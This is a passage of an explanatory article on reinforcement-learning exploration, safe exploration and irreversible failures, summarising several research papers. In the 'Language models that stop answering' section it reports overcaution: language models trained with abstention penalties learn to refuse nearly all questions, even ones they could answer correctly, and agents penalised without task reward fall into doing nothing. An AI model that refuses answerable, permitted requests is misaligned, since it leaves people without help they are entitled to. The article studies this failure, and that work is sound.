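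Wagner and colleagues compare the method to optimistic initial values, because each repeat makes untried actions look better by comparison. They combine it with several cropped views of the agent's surroundings, from 9 × 9 cells down to 2 × 1. Walking into a wall leaves the smallest view unchanged, so it counts as a repeat in that view, and what the agent learns applies to every wall that looks the same. The method needed less experience than competing methods on a variety of MiniGrid and MiniHack tasks, with three runs per agent. The main difficulty in these tasks is finding a rare reward rather than overcoming a learned fear.

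### Language models that stop answering

To reduce false statements, developers sometimes train language models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The model should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% when λ is 4.5. Refusing carries no penalty, but a model that almost always refuses produces hardly any answers to learn from.

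Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, measured how training changed whether Qwen2.5 models answered or refused short factual questions. The model's first token decided which it did. The training set had enough hard questions that answering everything would lose points on average. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 other questions that it could answer well. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

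The learned avoidance had spread from the hard questions. When Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A short calculation shows how avoidance can spread. With λ at 4.5, answering a question with a 95% chance of success earns 0.725 on average, while answering one with a 20% chance loses 3.4. If both kinds are equally common and share the weights that determine whether the agent answers, training on average pushes it strongly towards refusing.

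The refusals then persist because the learning signal disappears. If p is the probability of answering, the push on that decision is

p (1 − p) × [average gain from answering − β (v − v₀)]

where v is the model's current tendency to answer (the logarithm of the odds) and v₀ its original tendency. The β term comes from a standard part of training that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. One might expect it to prevent the collapse, but the factor p (1 − p) shrinks both terms. It is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.00002 at the level the model eventually reached. The average reward meanwhile rises from negative towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

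In the one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 updates. The model then began answering again, and the median probability returned to 1.0. The smaller model did not recover in 8,000 updates.

Che and colleagues also found that a popular training method, GRPO, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO generates a group of G responses to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If only one response is an answer and the others are refusals, the answer scores √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ is. The threshold for answering then moves to 50%.

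Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. It earns reward for correct answers and for accurate confidence. Developers apply the threshold only at deployment. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The experiments cover one family of models, and Che and colleagues chose the question mix to meet the conditions for collapse. They also note that other teams have trained models with λ at 1 without runaway refusal.

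A high refusal rate can be reasonable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a logic puzzle that a model trained without a penalty solved in 40.6% of attempts and got wrong in 48.4%. Training with a penalty cut wrong answers to 7.8% and raised refusals from 0% to 70.3%. With a penalty of 5, the model refused every time. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of success is above 83%, so refusing was reasonable unless the model could recognise its good attempts. On another puzzle, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 93.8% to 9.4% and raised correct ones to 42.2%.

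Penalties can also work well for language models that act as agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised specific forbidden actions, such as destructive shell commands, while still rewarding completed tasks. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Success rates were similarly low without the penalty (12%) and with it (10%), but the penalised agents took about three times as many productive actions.

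When Li and Shi used the penalty without any reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the *inaction trap*, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. The same problem can arise when a reward exists but the agent never reaches it. If every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same outcome reward, and only the penalty distinguishes them. The agents on the hidden path were in much the same position, because they could in principle earn a reward of +1 but had experienced only the penalty for falling.

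Li and Shi therefore also reward the permitted alternative to a forbidden action, and start training with a few scripted examples of that alternative for the agent to imitate. Without these additions, agents didn't reliably learn to complete the tasks and follow the rules.

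## When is the avoidance right, and how can an agent test it safely?

So far the door has been worth taking, so every escape from the safe loop has counted as a success. Suppose instead that the door fails with a chance of 0.6. It is then worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

Pacing between the rooms earns 0 and the door's true value is below 0, so the safe loop is now the best policy. A greedy agent with alpha at 0.5 stops trying the door after its first bad outcome, which takes 1.7 tries on average, and loses about 3.3 in total. If the first try fails, the agent's estimate for the door is −5, which is too low, but it is still right to avoid the door.

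In this case, the exploration methods do harm. An epsilon-greedy agent picks the door at random about once in 20 visits to B. Each time, it keeps taking the door until the next failure and loses another 3.3 in reward on average.

### How much one bad outcome tells

After an unlucky first try, the agent's table looks the same whichever door it faces. A bad outcome is only three times likelier at the worse door (0.6 against 0.2), which is weak evidence. If both doors were equally likely at the start, the chance that this is the better one falls from 1/2 to 1/4. One more try is then worth

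0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × (−2) = 0

on average, exactly what pacing earns. But the try also brings information. A good outcome, which has a chance of one half, raises the average value of the next try to 1.2. A bad one lowers it to −1.2, and the agent can stop. With many episodes ahead, it should therefore try again.

Ten tries distinguish the doors fairly well. If the agent keeps using the door only when at most three of the ten tries fail, it wrongly gives up the better door about 12% of the time and keeps the worse one about 5% of the time. The total reward over the ten tries averages −20 at the worse door and +60 at the better one.

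### When a failure is final

This test assumes that the agent can continue after a failure. If the next failure leads to an *irreversible state*, one from which the agent can never recover, the agent also loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. Suppose its other tasks are worth 100 in total.

| What the agent knows about the door | Average result of one more try | The same if failure is final |
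|---|---|---|
| It fails 20% of the time | 6 | −14 |
| It fails 60% of the time | −2 | −62 |
| Either is possible, after one bad outcome | 0 | −50 |

Taking even the better door is now a mistake. Each try gains 6 on average but has a 20% chance of losing the other work, so it is worthwhile only if that work is worth less than 30. An agent with no other work should still take the better door every time, because it gets an average of four good outcomes before the failure, for an average total of 30 including the failure.

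Testing also loses most of its value, because the agent can't use what it learns from a failure it can't recover from. Only about 11% of agents would survive ten tries of the better door.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't account for this difference, because its update assigns zero value to the future after the door whether only the episode has ended or the agent has stopped for good. The designer has to include the lost work in the reward, for example by giving a permanent failure a reward of −110.

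### Exploration that ignores harm

The main objection to the exploration methods described so far is that they can lead an agent into harm. Random moves, optimistic initial values and count-based bonuses all lead it to try actions it knows little about, without estimating how much harm those actions could do. Curiosity based on prediction errors can even draw an agent towards dangers with random outcomes.

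Persistent exploration can be more dangerous than moving at random. If the corridor of three risky moves ended in an irreversible state, an optimistic agent would get there much sooner than one that moves at random. In a video game this would only end the episode, but a robot helicopter that flies into the ground can't start again.

Caution alone doesn't solve the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a case called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Trying an action could trap the agent in low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing the high reward. No method can guarantee high reward in this case without further assumptions, so any method for safe exploration must get some knowledge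 from elsewhere.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a stronger negative result. They considered agents that can't rule out any environment a computer program could describe. There are no episodes or restarts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in all of these environments, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. An agent in an irreversible state easily meets this modest standard, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

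The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way for the agent to approach the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction. The agent will eventually destroy itself unless it stops having opportunities to do so. They call an agent that has lost these opportunities incapacitated, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

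The proof has two steps:

1. *The agent must try everything infinitely often.* Suppose it stopped trying some behaviour after n attempts. Another possible environment looks identical up to that point but gives maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent must also do well there, so it can't stop.
2. *Repeated risk becomes certainty.* If some behaviour destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

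With the better door's failure rate of 0.2, about one agent in 70,000 would survive 50 tries.

A slightly weaker version of the result covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time end up the same way, even in environments with a heaven.

The theorem gives no bound on how long destruction takes. It also doesn't apply to an agent that knows enough to rule out some environments, or to one that stops exploring, such as a greedy agent in the safe loop, which isn't asymptotically optimal. The convergence proof for Q-learning has a similar problem, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible once the agent enters an irreversible state.

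### When it is rational to stop

An agent can also stop exploring for good reasons. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward will stay at 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

At the first step, the agent assigns a 25% probability to the second action already giving a reward. Trying it once and returning to the safe action if it fails is worth 0.5875 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is then only about 1%, and a further try is worth at most 0.455. The agent should stop trying, even though it may miss a reward of 1 per step forever.

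This agent behaves just like one in the safe loop, but it has compared what it might lose by trying again with what it might learn. The greedy agent uses only its current estimate.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, the mentor chooses the action with some probability. This probability is higher when the agent expects to learn more about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. When the mentor doesn't choose, the agent takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs.

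They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Deferring becomes rarer because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot. Once it can accurately predict the results of the mentor's behaviour, it chooses a worse plan only if it misjudges that plan, and experience corrects the mistake.

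In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of being irreversible, and an agent that entered such a cell received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where these cells were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The three agents explored until they fell into an irreversible cell. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

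The designer needs a mentor who won't cause the harm in question, and the agent's initial beliefs must give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual way of behaving. Even then, only the exploration is as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still destroy itself when acting on its own mistaken beliefs. In the two rooms, a mentor who never takes the door would give the agent no evidence about it, and the agent would be guaranteed only the 0 that this mentor earns.

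Plaut and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by having the agent ask for help when its current state is unlike any in which it has received relevant advice. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run. As runs get longer, the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both fall towards zero. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment and no resets.

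It does need a way to measure how similar two states are, and advice must carry over between similar states. Formally, following advice from state s′ in state s may raise the chance of disaster by at most a constant times the distance between them. The agent also becomes independent slowly if a state has many dimensions. With n dimensions and T steps, the bound on requests for help grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

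Leaving out constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

### Separating danger from ignorance

Without a mentor, the agent must work out for itself which of its fears are justified. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The environment reports harm as a *cost*, separate from the reward. The short route passes a place where there is sometimes a guard. Its cost is 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The long route always has a cost of 4. The agent must keep the average cost in the worst 5% of episodes below 5.

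With a guard present 15% of the time, the short route carries an average penalty of 4.7, so an agent that considers only averages takes it. But in the worst 5% of episodes the penalty is 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route.

The existing risk-averse method, WCSAC, often took neither route. Avoiding the short one was justified, but McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC also overestimated the danger of the long one and explored too little to correct the estimate. Early penalties made other neural-network agents similarly conservative.

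Their own method, ORAC, trains several networks to estimate costs and two to estimate rewards. The networks tend to disagree about actions the agent has rarely tried. ORAC uses this disagreement in three steps:

1. It estimates the reward of an action optimistically, as the average of the networks' estimates plus a multiple of their spread.
2. It estimates the worst-case cost optimistically too, as the average minus a multiple of the spread.
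3. It shifts the agent's usual action a limited distance in the direction that increases the optimistic reward minus a weight times the optimistic cost.

The weight is

λ − (cost limit − optimistic cost), or 0 if this is negative

where λ is a weight the agent learns during training. If λ is 2 and the limit is 5, an optimistic cost of 4 gives a weight of 1, while a cost of 8 gives a weight of 5. The agent is therefore bolder where the limit seems safe and more cautious where it doesn't.

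More experience reduces the disagreement between networks but doesn't make the guard's appearances less random. ORAC can therefore assign an optimistic value to the uncertain long route and still avoid the short one. The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with the agent taking the long route.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 8 |

In early experiments the agents got stuck in the upper right corner and didn't explore the long route enough, so McCarthy and colleagues added a small reward in that corner to encourage them to explore the route.

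The gains elsewhere were smaller. In a robot navigation task, ORAC's average reward was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a harder version of the task, both methods exceeded the cost limit at the stricter of two risk settings. In a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, ORAC earned clearly more reward and stayed within the limit.

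ORAC requires the designer to supply the cost signal, the cost limit and the level of risk to guard against. It aims for a safe policy by the end of training but doesn't guarantee safety during training. It would therefore suit a feared state where the agent can fail repeatedly, but not one where a single failure is irreversible.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Another approach is to learn to stay safe before exploring. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a *safety policy* in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. A second policy then learned to reach various goals, and the safety policy took over whenever the situation became too risky. They measured risk by how many steps the safety policy would need, in the worst 10% of cases, to return the system to a safe region. The best versions also accounted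 for how close the system would come to failure.

They tested this in two simulated environments where doing nothing leads to failure. In the first, a cart had to reach target positions while balancing a pole. In 500,000 training steps, no run had more than 27 mistakes, and some had none. However, the agent reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method that ignored safety. Some goals lay close to the edge, and the safety policy kept the cart away from there. In the second environment, a drone made at most seven mistakes in a million steps and reached almost as many goals as the standard method.

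The results depended heavily on the threshold for taking over. The cart did best when the safety policy took over once recovery would need more than 70 steps and handed back control once it would need fewer than 30. With both thresholds at 30, the cart never failed but reached very few goals. A safety policy that takes over too early can therefore keep the agent looping in safe states.

All of the cart's mistakes at the best setting happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the pretraining. One safety policy made none in three runs, while the worst made more than 25. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state and a function that measures how close the system is to failure. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way everywhere, so that what the agent learns about balance in one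 place applies in another.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for a similar approach called SOOPER. The agent starts with a policy that is safe but not very good. Before each action, it adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches a fixed budget, it switches to the safe policy at once.

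The agent does its riskier exploration inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends wherever the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn. This encourages it to find behaviour that is safe and better. A bonus for uncertainty in the model leads it to places where it can learn more.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode and the average loss compared with the best safe policy falls towards zero. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

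The proof assumes a safe starting policy, known limits on how abruptly the environment can change from one state to the next, and a model with reliable error estimates. The agent must also return to a start state after each episode. Learning from a single run without resets is still an open problem. The budget limits the expected total cost, which is weaker than a limit on the chance of entering a particular state.

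The two rooms show why smooth changes matter. Suppose a failure costs 1 and the budget is 0.3. The original door has an expected cost of 0.2, which is within the budget, but the changed door exceeds it. An agent that assumes the worst about an untried door expects a cost close to 1, so it goes back in both cases. No harmless action in room B would tell it anything about the door, whereas the car can learn about a sharp turn by taking a gentler one.

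### Exploring around costly places

Sometimes the agent can reach new states without passing through the danger. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a way of measuring distance that favors such detours. Some exploration methods use the *successor representation*, which records how soon and how often an agent starting in one state can expect to visit another. This representation ignores rewards, so it doesn't distinguish a dangerous shortcut from any other short path.

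The *default representation* takes rewards into account. For a pair of states s and s′, it adds up

probability of the path × e^(total reward on the path / λ)

over all paths from s to s′, where λ is a positive constant. The probabilities come from a *default policy*, such as moving at random. If an ordinary step gives −1 and a dangerous tile gives −20, entering that tile reduces the second factor as much as 20 ordinary steps do.

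Their exploration method, RACE, repeatedly learns this representation from experience, uses it to train a multi-step behaviour that leads to less explored areas, and collects new experience with that behaviour. On four grids with −20 tiles, RACE avoided the penalised tiles better than an equivalent method based on the successor representation. It visited slightly fewer states, because detours take time. When Tse and colleagues combined each method with Q-learning, the agent with RACE learned much faster, since the other method often led its agent to the goal through penalised tiles first.

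RACE needs a default policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, and a negative reward in every nonterminal state. The designer doesn't have to mark the dangerous tiles, but the agent has to step on one to discover its penalty, so the method reduces repeated harm but can't prevent the first accident. Tse and colleagues tested it only in tabular form, and large penalties can cause numerical problems because the formula uses exponentials. RACE would also do little for the agent in room B, where the only way forward is through the door.
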